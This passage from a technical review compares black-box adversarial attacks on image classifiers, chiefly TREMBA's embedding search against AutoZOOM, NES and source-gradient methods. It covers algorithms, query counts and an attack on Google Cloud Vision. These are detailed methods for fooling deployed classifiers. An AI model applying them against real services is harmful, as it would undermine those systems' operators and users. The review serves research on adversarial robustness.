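4. From the scores, the attacker computes a loss Lᵢ for each image. It is the same loss as in training, with the victim in place of the source model.
5. The attacker updates the code:

z ← z − (η/b) Σ Lᵢ (νᵢ − z)/σ².

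The learning rate η was 3 for targeted attacks on ImageNet and 5 for untargeted ones. Each iteration uses twenty queries, plus one more if the attacker also checks the image made from the updated code.

The update pushes z away from each sample with a positive loss, and a higher loss pushes it harder. Suppose the target class currently trails by 3, and two samples on opposite sides of z return losses of 2.9 and 3.1. The pushes nearly cancel, and the remainder moves z towards the sample with the lower loss. The published algorithm draws its samples independently, so the pushes cancel only partially. With ten opposite pairs, as in the attack by Ilyas and colleagues, the equal parts of each pair's pushes would cancel exactly, using the same number of queries.

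The attacker can compute this loss without the victim's raw scores if the service returns the probabilities of all classes, because the difference between the logarithms of two probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding raw scores.

Unlike the earlier NES attack, TREMBA uses the estimated gradient itself, not just its signs, because other researchers had found that this worked better. Huang and Zhang also added momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, and reduced the learning rate during the search. They used twenty samples for every method for a fair comparison, although TREMBA needed fewer queries with ten. In untargeted attacks on DenseNet121, it averaged 150 queries with ten samples and 172 with twenty.

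On ImageNet, TREMBA's targeted attacks averaged about 1,000 queries, enough for roughly fifty updates. Those updates test about 1,000 directions in total, fewer than the code's 1,568 dimensions, so a typical search ends before it could have measured the slope along every dimension. To work that quickly, the search must either start close to success or have many useful directions to choose from.

### Starting from a better code

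The encoder produces z₀ in one pass, using weights that have to suit all 49,000 training images. For a particular image, there may be a better code. Huang and Zhang therefore tested a variant, TREMBA_OSP (for "optimized starting point"), that improves the code on the source model before the first query:

z₀* = the z that minimises max( F_s(x + ε·tanh(D(z)))_y − maxⱼ≠ᵧ F_s(x + ε·tanh(D(z)))ⱼ , −κ ).

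This is the untargeted training loss, but the minimisation changes only z and keeps the decoder's weights fixed. The attacker has full access to the source model, so they can compute the exact gradient with respect to z without any queries. Huang and Zhang took 100 gradient steps with κ = 100, then ran the usual search from z₀*.

Huang and Zhang developed the variant for adversarially trained victim models, where they thought the encoder's first guess was weaker. The variant raised the success rate after the first few queries. Over the whole search, the average number of queries fell on ImageNet but roughly doubled on CIFAR-10. One possible reason for the increase is that a code tuned closely to the source model can be a worse starting point for searching against another model, but they did not investigate this.

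### Why searching the embedding might be easier

Huang and Zhang argue that, among all possible pixel perturbations, the ones that fool the victim on a given image usually lie in a few small regions, so a search takes a long time to find them. A decoder trained on the source model mostly produces patterns that are likely to work on other networks too. Successful perturbations should therefore be more widely spread among those the decoder can produce, or in Huang and Zhang's words "much less concentrated".

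The idea fits with the earlier calculation, in which a smaller space helped only if it held more than its random share of the gradient. The link becomes clearer if one looks at what a step in z does to the image. Let g be the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the perturbation. Let J be the matrix that records how much each pixel value of δ changes when each number in z changes slightly. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is Jᵀg. A small step against it, −ηJᵀg, changes the perturbation by about

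−η J Jᵀ g.

Gradient descent on the pixels would change it by −ηg. The extra factor JJᵀ removes every part of g outside the directions that the decoder can produce near the current code, of which there are at most 1,568. It also enlarges the remaining parts by different amounts, most along directions in which a small change in the code makes a large change in the image. If training has made those directions useful against many classifiers, each step achieves more than a step in a random subspace of the same size; otherwise, JJᵀ only hinders the attack.

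The tanh function also affects J. Its slope is 1 − tanh², which is close to zero for any pixel value near +ε or −ε. Small changes in the code hardly move such pixels, so the search mostly changes the others. This may matter in practice because training with a large κ favors perturbations with many pixels at the limit.

Huang and Zhang did not measure how concentrated the successful perturbations are in either space. They could have drawn random codes near z₀ and random pixel perturbations of the same size, and counted how many fool the victim. They also did not measure ρ, here the fraction of the victim's gradient, by length, that lies within the decoder's directions. They could have calculated it for all the ImageNet victims here, because they had full access to those models. Of the two measurements, ρ would be more informative, because NES depends on slopes and does not need to hit a successful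 perturbation by chance.

Huang and Zhang tested whether reducing the dimension is enough. They added pooling layers to AutoZOOM's autoencoder to shorten its code to 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 numbers, then repeated the untargeted attacks on ImageNet. AutoZOOM's success rate on the four victims fell from 94–96% to 64–72%. They also tested Trans-P-RGF, an attack that combines random directions with the source model's gradient. When they reduced the space of its random directions to the size of TREMBA's embedding, it needed more queries on three of the four victims and fewer on DenseNet121. These results rule out the explanation that any sufficiently short code would do as well as TREMBA's. They do not show how much TREMBA depends on the length of its code, since Huang and Zhang did not report results for a longer or shorter one.

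The low query counts are harder to interpret because TREMBA differs from pixel search both in the space it searches and in starting from a perturbation that already fools the source models. One could separate these effects by running pixel search from TREMBA's first perturbation and the embedding search from an arbitrary code. Huang and Zhang come close to the first test with Trans-NES, which searches pixels from a perturbation computed on the same source models. It needed about seven to eight times as many queries as TREMBA for the tench target, which suggests that a good start is only part of the explanation. However, Trans-NES computes its start with iterated gradient steps, so it starts from a different perturbation than TREMBA does.

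### What the decoder cannot produce

The search can find only perturbations that the decoder produces from some code z. On ImageNet, these perturbations form a surface of at most 1,568 dimensions in a 150,528-dimensional space. If none of them fools the victim on a particular image, more queries will not help, because the search never changes the decoder. A pixel search is not limited to this surface and may still succeed with enough queries.

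The decoder also receives information about the image only through z, so the set of perturbations it can produce is the same for every image. The image determines only where the search starts and which perturbations work. Sharing this set across images may help with transfer, since a pattern that works on many images and four networks is less likely to rely on peculiarities of one of them. But the set may contain no perturbation that works well on an unusual image.

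Restricting the search to the decoder's range seems to matter little on ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Within 50,000 queries, TREMBA failed on fewer than 4% of images for the tench target, and it failed less often than pixel-based NES on every victim. Even those failures may not be due to the decoder, since the search may have missed a code that worked. On MNIST, TREMBA's success rate was slightly below that of Trans-NES on two of the three victims, as expected if a few images had no successful perturbation in the decoder's range. Cai and colleagues agree that the range is usually large enough, though they attribute their own attack's better performance to a more varied set of perturbations with fewer dimensions to search.

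Other designs let the image influence the set of possible perturbations. *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (2020) replaces the decoder with a conditional flow model, an invertible network that takes Gaussian noise z and the original image and produces a perturbation. The network is trained on source models, and the attack on the victim reuses the learned weights. Because the mapping from z to the perturbation is invertible, z must contain as many numbers as the perturbation. The model therefore excludes no perturbation in advance, but z is no longer a short code. The model can still provide a better distribution to sample from.

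*Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (2023) also draws perturbations from a distribution that depends on the image. It trains its generator on many tasks, each pairing an image with a target model, so the generator learns general knowledge about how to perturb different images. This matters because a limited query budget lets the attacker try only a few samples on the victim.

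### One generator for many target classes

TREMBA needs a separate generator for each target class, so an attacker who wants to be able to choose any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes has to train 1,000 generators. This requirement also limited the experiments of Cai and colleagues, who could not run TREMBA on the target classes that came with their test images and instead used the six for which generators were available. They also kept Huang and Zhang's four source networks, because training a generator for each class against a larger ensemble would have taken a lot of computation and been hard to tune.

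Huang and Zhang suggested that a conditional generator that takes the target class as input could replace the separate generators. Several groups have since built such networks. In *Towards Multiple Black-boxes Attack via Adversarial Example Generation Network*, Duan, Li and colleagues encode the image and the target class together, then use several decoders to attack several black boxes at once. The encoding step resembles TREMBA's, except that the attacker can choose the class after training.

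Gao and colleagues compared ESMA, a single generator, with TTP, an earlier method that trains one generator per class. ESMA receives the target class as a vector, and its training has two stages. The first arranges the class vectors so that the distances and angles between them match those between the source model's average outputs for the classes. The second trains the generator to perturb an image so that the source model's output for it resembles the model's output for an "easy" photograph of the target class. A photograph is easy if a classifier whose training was stopped early has a low loss on it and that loss changes little when the pixels change.

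Gao and colleagues chose easy photographs because they expect different networks to agree about them. They prove a bound on the average difference between two networks' outputs near a training image, and the bound shrinks as more training images of the same class lie nearby. Easy photographs tend to lie in regions dense with such images. The bound weakens as the number of dimensions grows, so it is little guide to the size of the effect for real images. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, aiming at easy photographs raised targeted transfer by about one to three percentage points over aiming at random photographs of the class. The gain over an ordinary classification loss was less than one point in every case.

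The main comparison used ten ImageNet classes and a perturbation budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. With ResNet-50 as the source model, ESMA's perturbations had an average success rate of 51.8% across seven victim models, against 43.1% for TTP. ESMA also averaged higher with each of the other three source models. ESMA has 4.4 million weights in total, while TTP has 7.8 million for each class, and ESMA took 71% to 88% as long to train. One network can therefore handle ten classes without lowering the success rate. It is less clear whether learning the classes together improves success, because ESMA and TTP also use different losses, and ten classes are far fewer than ImageNet's 1,000.

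Later work has changed how the generator receives the target. *Dual-Flow* (2025) describes a shift from separate generators to ones that take class labels or text embeddings, mainly to reduce the computation needed for training. *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares C-GSP with CGNC. C-GSP uses a list of zeros with a single 1 at the target class, which identifies the class but carries no information about what it looks like or which other classes are similar. CGNC uses an embedding from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, and performs better. *AIM* (2025) replaces the label with a guiding photograph of the target, which the generator receives along with the image to perturb. Training brings the two images closer in both the source model's final scores and its intermediate layers.

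ESMA, CGNC and AIM generate perturbations for transfer and don't use the victim model's outputs to improve them. Adding TREMBA's search to such a generator may require changing its design. For example, ESMA's generator is a U-Net, a network with connections that carry image details past its narrowest layer directly to the output half. Changing that layer's values would therefore control only part of the perturbation, whereas TREMBA's decoder builds the whole perturbation from z.

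## Measured results: TREMBA, AutoZOOM and pixel search

### Targeted attacks on ImageNet

Huang and Zhang ran their main comparison on the 1,000 ImageNet photographs held out from the generator's training, excluding any that the victim model already misclassified. The target class was tench, the perturbation budget was ε = 0.03125, and each attack could make up to 50,000 queries per image. Every attack used 20 samples per step and a learning rate tuned for that attack.

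"Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding" compares TREMBA and AutoZOOM with three kinds of pixel search. NES estimates gradients and starts from the original photograph. Trans-NES runs the same search from a perturbation computed on the source models. CombOpt, an attack by Moon and colleagues, uses combinatorial optimisation instead of gradient estimates. TREMBA and Trans-NES used the same four source models, and the other three attacks used none.

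The table gives the average number of queries on each victim, with the success rate in brackets.

| Attack | Source models | VGG19 | ResNet34 | DenseNet121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREMBA | yes | 853 (98.5%) | 1,206 (96.4%) | 1,124 (98.5%) | 1,210 (99.2%) |
| Trans-NES | yes | 6,854 (96.3%) | 8,737 (96.0%) | 8,627 (96.6%) | 9,375 (98.0%) |
| CombOpt | no | 9,767 (93.8%) | 8,024 (94.9%) | 6,970 (97.4%) | 8,575 (96.9%) |
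| NES | no | 12,283 (94.9%) | 14,418 (93.9%) | 12,538 (95.7%) | 10,276 (97.8%) |
| AutoZOOM | no | 40,195 (25.8%) | 39,681 (26.3%) | 37,628 (32.0%) | 39,689 (27.0%) |

NES needed 8 to 14 times as many queries as TREMBA and failed on more images. CombOpt, a stronger form of pixel search, needed 6 to 11 times as many queries as TREMBA. It also beat Trans-NES on three of the four victim models, so a better search method can help more than a starting point from the source models.

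The number of queries Trans-NES needs depends on how its starting perturbation is computed. The figures in the table are for one built up over many small gradient steps. When Huang and Zhang computed it in a single step, Trans-NES needed between 9,983 and 14,090 queries, about as many as NES without a starting perturbation.

When the experiment was repeated with the other five target classes, TREMBA had the highest success rate at almost every number of queries. The six classes are numbers 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 in ImageNet's list, so they were probably not picked for being easy. However, all six are animals, so the results don't cover targets such as tools, vehicles or buildings.

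### How the averages treat failures

An average taken only over successful attacks would flatter a method that succeeds on a few easy images and fails on the rest. Huang and Zhang therefore adjusted each average to account for failures. If a method succeeds on a share s of the images, using q queries on average when it does, and the best method in the comparison succeeds on a share s_max, the adjusted average is

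[(s_max − s)·50,000 + s·q] / s_max.

In other words, a method pays the full 50,000 queries for each image by which it falls short of the best method.

For AutoZOOM on VGG19, the success rate s is 0.2580, s_max is 0.9847 (TREMBA's success rate), and the adjusted average is 40,195. Multiplying 40,195 by 0.9847 gives about 39,580. Failures account for (0.9847 − 0.2580) × 50,000, or 36,335, of that total. The remaining 3,245 comes from the successes, and dividing it by 0.2580 gives q ≈ 12,600.

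So when AutoZOOM succeeded on VGG19, it took about 12,600 queries. The same calculation gives about 12,000 on the other three victim models, and between 9,700 and 13,500 for NES. AutoZOOM needed about as many queries as NES when it succeeded, but it succeeded on only a quarter to a third of the images, and those were probably the easier ones. Over 90% of its reported average on VGG19 comes from the queries counted for failed attacks.

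The formula also slightly favours the best method, because it excludes that method's own failures. TREMBA had the highest success rate on all four victims, so its average of 853 on VGG19 excludes the 1.5% of images where it failed. Counting each failure as 50,000 queries for every method would raise TREMBA's average there to about 1,600 and NES's to about 12,900. Across the four victims, NES would then need 5 to 8 times as many queries as TREMBA. TREMBA's lead would still be large, but the usual way of quoting it makes it look almost twice as large.

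Using the same number of samples for every attack made less difference. In untargeted attacks on DenseNet121, Trans-NES needed about five times as many queries as TREMBA when both used 20 samples per step. It needed about four times as many when each used its best setting, which was 50 samples for Trans-NES, where it averaged 639 queries, and ten for TREMBA.

### Untargeted attacks, larger budgets and MNIST

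Huang and Zhang also ran untargeted attacks and repeated both kinds at ε = 0.05. The table gives the lowest and highest adjusted averages across the same four victim models.

| Attack | Untargeted, ε = 0.03125 | Untargeted, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREMBA | 61–183 | 8–27 | 224–443 |
| Trans-NES | 441–838 | 74–235 | 1,968–3,731 |
| NES | 872–1,255 | 640–850 | 5,610–8,003 |
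| AutoZOOM | 3,754–5,184 | 1,481–1,743 | 25,836–30,032 |

In untargeted attacks, nearly every method succeeded on nearly every image. AutoZOOM was the exception at the smaller budget, with 94–96% success. It also needed three to six times as many queries as NES. Its failed attacks explain part of this gap, but even its successful ones took between about 1,950 and 2,400 queries, roughly twice as many as NES. Searching the code of an image autoencoder therefore took more queries here than searching the pixels directly. According to Huang and Zhang, Cheng and colleagues and Guo and colleagues also found that AutoZOOM sometimes did worse than NES.

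Tu and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet, but their pixel search used one random direction per step, whereas NES here used twenty samples and a learning rate tuned for it. An attack's lead over "pixel search" therefore means little without details of how that search was sampled and tuned.

At ε = 0.05, TREMBA averaged eight queries on both VGG19 and MobileNetV2. Since each update takes twenty queries, the first perturbation must have fooled the victim model on at least 60% of the images. At this ε, untargeted TREMBA is mostly a transfer attack, and the embedding search is needed only for the remaining images. Targeted attacks test the search better because their first perturbations are likely to transfer much less often.

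On MNIST, Huang and Zhang trained four small networks, all about 99% accurate, and used one as the source model and the other three as victims. The first victim had the same architecture as the source but different weights, the second had a different convolutional design, and the third had no convolutional layers. In untargeted attacks at ε = 0.2, TREMBA averaged 1,064, 1,359 and 470 queries on these victims, while Trans-NES averaged 2,113, 4,691 and 818. TREMBA saved the most queries on the second victim, so its advantage did not depend on the victim sharing the source's architecture.

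AutoZOOM did much better on MNIST than on ImageNet. It averaged 2,645 queries on the second victim, compared with 5,428 for NES, and 823 on the third, compared with 1,183. On the first victim, its adjusted average was higher than that of NES (5,874 against 4,380) because it failed more often, but its successful attacks took about 3,400 queries, compared with about 4,000 for NES. One possible reason for the better results on MNIST is that AutoZOOM's code for a digit has a quarter as many numbers as the image, while its code for a 224×224 photograph has only about 2% as many, so the code for a digit may leave out much less.

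### Why AutoZOOM's success rate fell from 100% to 26%

AutoZOOM succeeded on all 50 ImageNet photographs in its own paper, but its success rate was 26% to 32% in Huang and Zhang's targeted attacks. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) warn in *Back in Black*, a survey of 20 black-box attacks, that such success rates are often not comparable. They list three conditions that a paper may or may not require for success: the classifier gives a wrong answer, the attack stays within a query budget, and the perturbation stays within a size limit.

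Their example is a pair of untargeted attacks on Inception-v3. The reported success rates were 92.2% for Square Attack and 100% for ZO-ADMM. These rates are not directly comparable, because ZO-ADMM's rate included any misclassified image, however large the perturbation, while Square Attack had to keep its perturbations within a fixed Euclidean length.

AutoZOOM's two success rates differ in the same way. Tu and colleagues set no hard limit on the perturbation's size, so with enough queries their attack could enlarge it until the attack worked. Huang and Zhang limited the change in each pixel value to 0.03125.

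Their own results suggest that this limit mattered a great deal. When they raised it to 0.05, AutoZOOM's targeted success rate roughly doubled, to between 51% and 60%. The original limit still allows a fairly large total change. If every pixel value changes by 0.03125, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of 0.03125 × √150,528, or about 12, more than twice the length of 5 that Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed in their tests. But the limit prevents an attack from making large changes in a few places, which a Euclidean penalty permits.

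The two papers' tests also differ in other ways, but these seem less important:

- **Samples per step.** Huang and Zhang replaced AutoZOOM's usual single random direction per step with 20 samples, which leaves far fewer steps for the same number of queries. This could have hurt AutoZOOM, but in their untargeted attacks on DenseNet121 it did worse with fewer samples. Its success rate was 90.9% with ten samples, 94.6% with 20 and 97.3% with 50. They did not report a test with one sample, and the best learning rate may depend on the number of samples.
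- **Query limit.** Tu and colleagues allowed about 200,000 queries on ImageNet, four times as many. But AutoZOOM averaged only 13,525 queries to its first success in their tests, so at most 27% of the images can have needed more than 50,000. The limit alone could not have lowered the success rate to 26%.
- **Victims.** Tu and colleagues attacked Inception-v3, which Guo and colleagues found relatively hard to attack, so the change of victim probably helped AutoZOOM, if it had any effect.

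The hard limit on each pixel is therefore the most likely main cause. The two figures are consistent because AutoZOOM can reliably find some perturbation that produces the target class, but often cannot find one that stays within a small ℓ∞ budget.

### Other possible reasons for TREMBA's lead

TREMBA's shorter code alone does not explain its lead. When Huang and Zhang shortened AutoZOOM's code to 512 numbers, its untargeted attacks succeeded on fewer images, and its adjusted average rose from about 4,000–5,000 queries to between 16,134 and 19,684.

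Most of that increase again comes from the queries counted for failed attacks. When the shortened version succeeded, it took roughly 2,400 to 4,000 queries, compared with about 2,000 to 2,400 before. It still worked fairly quickly on two thirds of the images but failed on the rest, as one would expect if, for many images, the shorter code could no longer produce any perturbation that worked within the budget.

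Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, found something similar when they attacked photographs reduced in size. The attacks succeeded less often, and measurements around sample images showed that the smaller images lay further from the classifier's decision boundary. They explain that an attacker confined to a plane may have to travel further to reach a surface than one who can move in three dimensions. The same reasoning applies to an attacker who searches a short code.

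The shortened code is only about a third as long as TREMBA's, though, so the experiment doesn't allow a direct comparison at equal length.

The two decoders in Huang and Zhang's comparison differ in architecture as well as in training. A cleaner test of the training objective would train one copy of a network to rebuild images and another to fool source models, then run the same search on both. Huang and Zhang apparently tried something close to this. They say their own architectures were "not suitable" for AutoZOOM, which is why they used its original design, but they give no results.

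TREMBA also computes its first perturbation from the source models, while AutoZOOM does not. Without a test that starts AutoZOOM from such a perturbation, the gap between the two attacks reflects the combined effect of TREMBA's better decoder, better starting point and access to four source models.

TREMBA's results may also depend on how closely the victims resemble the source models, which included smaller versions of two victims, VGG19 and ResNet34. TREMBA needed 12 to 14 times fewer queries than NES on those two, and 8 to 11 times fewer on the two unrelated victims. Zheng and colleagues tested transfer between twelve more varied networks from four families and found it substantial within every family. Between families it varied widely, and they could not predict it reliably from the type of architecture.

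However, similarity does not seem to explain most of TREMBA's lead. TREMBA needed about as many queries on ResNet34 as on the unrelated DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2. Trans-P-RGF, which uses the source models' gradients, was much more sensitive to the choice of victim. Its average rose from 2,262 queries on VGG19 to 10,048 on MobileNetV2, while TREMBA's rose only from 853 to 1,210. This supports Huang and Zhang's argument that a gradient from the source model is local information and can be misleading, while the decoder captures more general information.

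TREMBA also outperformed Trans-NES and Trans-P-RGF with smaller source ensembles that excluded ResNet18 (VGG16 and SqueezeNet, with or without GoogLeNet). Trans-NES and Trans-P-RGF also improved with more source networks, so this benefit is not specific to TREMBA or to the patterns in its perturbations.

Every source and victim in these tests was a convolutional network trained on the same ImageNet photographs. An attacker facing a real service may not know its network's architecture or training images.

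### Google Cloud Vision

Huang and Zhang tested an attack under those conditions on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns a list of labels for a picture. Because queries cost money, they used only ten ImageNet photographs and allowed 500 queries for each. They set ε to 0.05 and counted an attack as successful if it changed the top label.

| Attack | Successes out of 10 | Adjusted average queries | Approximate queries per success |
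|---|---|---|---|
| TREMBA | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Trans-NES | 7 | 114 | 4 |
| NES | 7 | 245 | 170 |
| AutoZOOM | 2 | 410 | 95 |

The last column removes the penalty for failures, which is 500 queries here. When Trans-NES succeeded, it took only about four queries. Its reported average of 114, which is 14 times TREMBA's, comes almost entirely from the penalty for succeeding on two fewer images than TREMBA.

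Both attacks seem to have succeeded mainly through transfer. If TREMBA used twenty samples per step, as in the other experiments, at least six of its nine successes must have come on the first query. The test is therefore better evidence of how well TREMBA's first perturbation transfers to an unknown system than of how well the subsequent search works. The difference between nine and seven successes on ten images could easily be chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the larger difference from AutoZOOM, but 500 queries is a very low limit for AutoZOOM, which averaged about 1,500 or more on every ImageNet network at the same ε.

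Changing the top label is also a weak test for a service that gives each picture several labels, since the new top label may be just as accurate as the old one. Huang and Zhang acknowledge this with the example of a shark photograph. After TREMBA's attack, the service labelled the picture "green", and the other labels were wrong too. They thought it was hard to say that the labels after the Trans-NES attack were wrong overall. This suggests that TREMBA's successful attacks may have caused more serious errors, but the paper shows only one such example. Having people judge the labels for all ten photographs would have been useful.

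There is little independent evidence about the attack on Google's service, which the published TREMBA code does not include. The GitHub user kubic71 tried to recreate it in a modified copy of that code, also named *TREMBA*, and reports examples of successful untargeted attacks but no success rate. TREMBA's ImageNet attacks are easier to check because their code is public. Cai and colleagues ran it, as mentioned earlier, and *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique* (2020) also describes running TREMBA and SimBA on ImageNet as baselines for a new attack, DAEGEN.

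### Comparisons with other attacks

Mahmood and Rathbun collected results from the original papers in one table. Among untargeted attacks at ε = 0.05, TREMBA averaged the fewest queries, 27 on ResNet34. Square Attack, which needs no source model or training, averaged 73 queries on ResNet50. Both attacks succeeded on every image.

Those two figures come from different experiments, and changing the victim model alone can produce a gap as large as the one between them. Square Attack averaged 197 queries on Inception-v3, 2.7 times as many as on ResNet50, and its figure in the table is also 2.7 times TREMBA's. ResNet34 and ResNet50 are much more alike than ResNet50 and Inception-v3, so TREMBA probably did need fewer queries, but we can't tell from the table how many fewer.

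The survey's three conditions also do not reflect that TREMBA needs four trained source models and 49,000 photographs, while Square Attack needs neither. Mahmood and Rathbun list both attacks as having no query budget, although Huang and Zhang stopped TREMBA after 50,000 queries and Andriushchenko and colleagues stopped Square Attack after 10,000.

Running all the attacks in one framework avoids many of these problems. Zheng and colleagues did this for 29 query-based attacks, 16 of them score-based, using the same images and victim models. They did not test TREMBA or AutoZOOM, so their results are only indirect evidence about those two. The best score-based attacks all combined queries with information from source models. MCG came first, and P-RGF and BASES were also among the leaders. Square Attack was the best of the random-search attacks that use no source model.

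This pattern makes TREMBA's lead over NES and AutoZOOM less surprising. Attacks that use a source model in several different ways need far fewer queries, including some with neither a decoder nor an embedding. Attributing TREMBA's lead to its embedding therefore requires comparing TREMBA with other attacks that use the same source models.

Results for NES also vary widely between papers. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, it succeeded on only 79% of images, even with a perturbation budget of 32 on the 0-to-255 scale. In Huang and Zhang's ImageNet tests, it succeeded on at least 93% with a quarter of that budget, even when it had to make the model predict a chosen class. Huang and Zhang had tuned the learning rate, used the full gradient estimate instead of only its signs, and allowed up to 50,000 queries. Their NES was therefore a fairly strong baseline, which makes TREMBA's lead over it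 more convincing.

Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with one image per class, and found that average results barely changed between sets, although results for individual images varied a great deal. Huang and Zhang's ImageNet tests used almost as many images, so chance is unlikely to explain the large differences between attacks.

TREMBA's ImageNet victims date from 2014 to 2018, and newer networks may be harder to attack. Zheng and colleagues compared five victims by dividing the average number of queries by the success rate. For most attacks, the hardest were ConvNeXt-T, a more recent convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer. ResNet-50 and a version of VGG-19 were the easiest. In plots of the classifiers' decisions, the older networks divided the space around the sample images into many small fragments, while the newer ones had larger,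 more continuous regions. This may explain the difference, since an attack on a newer network had further to go to reach a different class. TREMBA also needed the fewest queries on VGG19 in targeted attacks, and its averages of around 1,000 queries may underestimate the number needed for newer networks.

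## Other compact search spaces taken from source models or generators

Several attacks use source models without training a decoder, so they help show how much of TREMBA's success comes from its embedding. Some search among the source models' gradients, and one searches only the weights it gives each model. A few others use a trained generator, but differently from TREMBA.

### Searching among source gradients

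The simplest thing to take from a source model is its gradient at the current image. P-RGF, an attack from 2019, estimates the victim's gradient from random directions, but biases those directions towards the source model's gradient. It works out how strongly to bias them during the attack, though Lord and colleagues point out that the best amount depends on the victim's gradient, which the attacker does not know. The attack needs no training beyond that of the source model, and Cai and colleagues list its search space as 7,500 dimensions.

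In *Subspace Attack*, Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019) used source gradients directly as search directions. They first tested whether a smaller space helps if its directions are random. They ran the Bandits search method, with up to 2,000 queries per image, against a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 dimensions. Adding random dimensions beyond 500 barely changed the failure rate or the number of queries. With 2,000 dimensions, the attack failed on about 10% of images, roughly the same as when it searched every pixel. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which the size of a random subspace made little difference.

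They then built the space from the gradients of up to nine source models, and the attack failed much less often. They also measured how much of the victim's gradient lay outside each kind of space, and found that less lay outside the spaces built from source gradients than outside those built from random directions. This amount is essentially the quantity ρ that Huang and Zhang did not measure for TREMBA.

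At each step, the full attack picks one source model at random, computes that model's gradient at the current image, and uses two queries to adjust its running estimate of the victim's gradient along that direction. It also applies dropout, which switches off a random part of the source model each time. This varies the gradient between steps, so a few models can supply many directions.

Dropout mattered most when the source models were poor. Yan and colleagues trained five small networks on only 2,000 images, none of them from the victim's training set. Adding dropout cut the attack's failure rate on CIFAR-10 images from 9.6% to 0.3%. With dropout, the attack averaged 392 queries, compared with 713 for Bandits without a source model. When the source models had the same 50,000 training images as the victim, the average without dropout fell to 59 queries. The number of source models had less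 effect. With a single VGG-19 trained on the small set, the attack averaged 400 queries, almost the same as with all five networks.

On ImageNet, at ε = 0.05, untargeted attacks averaged 456 to 680 queries on three victim models, about half as many as Bandits needed. Targeted attacks averaged 7,695 queries, with a median of 3,200. TREMBA's targeted attacks averaged 224 to 443 queries at the same ε, but they were run against older victim models and used better-trained source models, so the embedding may explain only part of this difference.

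Yan and colleagues also attacked the small CIFAR-10 network from AutoZOOM's paper, this time limiting the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Their targeted attacks averaged 69 queries, compared with 206 for Bandits, which uses no source model, and 345 for AutoZOOM's autoencoder version. They quoted the AutoZOOM figure without rerunning the attack, which had no hard limit on the perturbation and so, if anything, had an easier task. On this network, reusing earlier gradient estimates, as Bandits does, seems to have saved more queries than searching the code of an image autoencoder.

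### Trying the source gradient first

Lord and colleagues' own attack, GFCS ("Gradient First, Coimage Second"), uses the source model even more directly. It takes a step of fixed length along the source model's gradient, queries the victim, and keeps the step if the victim's loss improves. If not, it tries the opposite step, and then the gradients of any other source models. It tries random directions only when all of these have failed, and returns to source gradients as soon as a random direction helps.

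The random directions come from a method called output-diversified sampling, or ODS. The attacker gives every class c a random weight w_c between −1 and 1 and computes

q = Σ w_c ∇f_c(x), scaled to length 1,

where f_c(x) is the source model's score for class c. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so these directions span at most 1,000 dimensions. The coimage in the attack's name is this space of mixtures.

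The space is useful because, by the chain rule, the gradient of any loss that depends only on the class scores is a weighted sum of the class-score gradients, Σ (∂L/∂f_c) ∇f_c(x). If the source and the victim responded to small changes in exactly the same way, the space would contain the victim's whole gradient, and ρ would be 1. Real networks differ, so ρ is lower, but the search still avoids many useless directions. Inception-v3 takes 268,203 numbers as input, and small changes along at least 267,203 dimensions have no first-order effect on its scores.

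The space has 1,000 dimensions, about two thirds as many as TREMBA's embedding, and needs no extra training. It also changes with the image and with every step of the attack, unlike the range of TREMBA's decoder.

Lord and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 2,000 ImageNet photographs per victim model, with at most 10,000 queries per photograph. They limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation to about 12 on 224×224 images. The table gives the median number of queries when the attacker has one source model, ResNet-152.

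| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF, usual settings | 128 | 62 | 282 |
| P-RGF, settings borrowed from ODS-RGF | 48 | 16 | 90 |
| ODS-RGF | 44 | 33 | 77 |
| SimBA-ODS, step length 0.2 | 117 | 91.5 | 275 |
| SimBA-ODS, step length 2 | 15 | 11 | 36 |
| SimBA++ | 30 | 5 | 59 |
| LeBA | 8 | no result | 27 |
| GFCS | 6 | 4 | 18 |

Every attack in the table succeeded on at least 95% of images. ODS-RGF and SimBA-ODS combine ODS directions with two existing search methods. SimBA++ changes pixels one at a time, favouring those where the source gradient is large, and occasionally tries a whole perturbation made on the source model. LeBA also retrains the source model to imitate the victim. Lord and colleagues ran this training on 1,000 separate images before the test, so LeBA's medians exclude the queries used for it. LeBA's code crashed on ResNet-50.

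Much of the difference between these attacks comes from their settings. Making the step ten times as long cut SimBA-ODS's median query count on VGG-16 from 117 to 15, and most of ODS-RGF's apparent advantage over P-RGF disappeared once both used the same settings. Lord and colleagues see this as evidence that earlier attacks used source models too cautiously because their designers overestimated how often gradient transfer fails.

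Their argument is consistent with their ablation, even though GFCS without the random directions succeeded on only 58.55% of images on VGG-16, 75.90% on ResNet-50 and 38.25% on Inception-v3. This version has no directions left once a gradient step and its opposite have both failed, so a single bad point can end the attack even if source gradients help at most steps. With four source models, the same version reached 98.65%, 96.50% and 80.20%. The full attack's query records also support the argument, since many images needed fewer than ten queries, almost all of them spent on source gradients.

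Source-model gradients are a good first guess for reaching any wrong class, but they are less reliable for targeted attacks, which must reach a chosen class. Even with four source models, targeted attacks on more than half of the images needed random directions at some point, and Lord and colleagues conclude that the attack would fail on most images without them.

In another experiment, they tested whether a learned set of directions could do as well if the same set was used for every image. They collected gradients of random class scores on a sample of images, extracted their main directions, and used these in SimBA. These directions worked better than single pixels or the main directions of variation in the photographs. Data about attacks was therefore more useful than data about images, which fits the difference between TREMBA and AutoZOOM. But the learned directions did no better than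 smooth cosine waves, which need no data, and GFCS was far more efficient than either.

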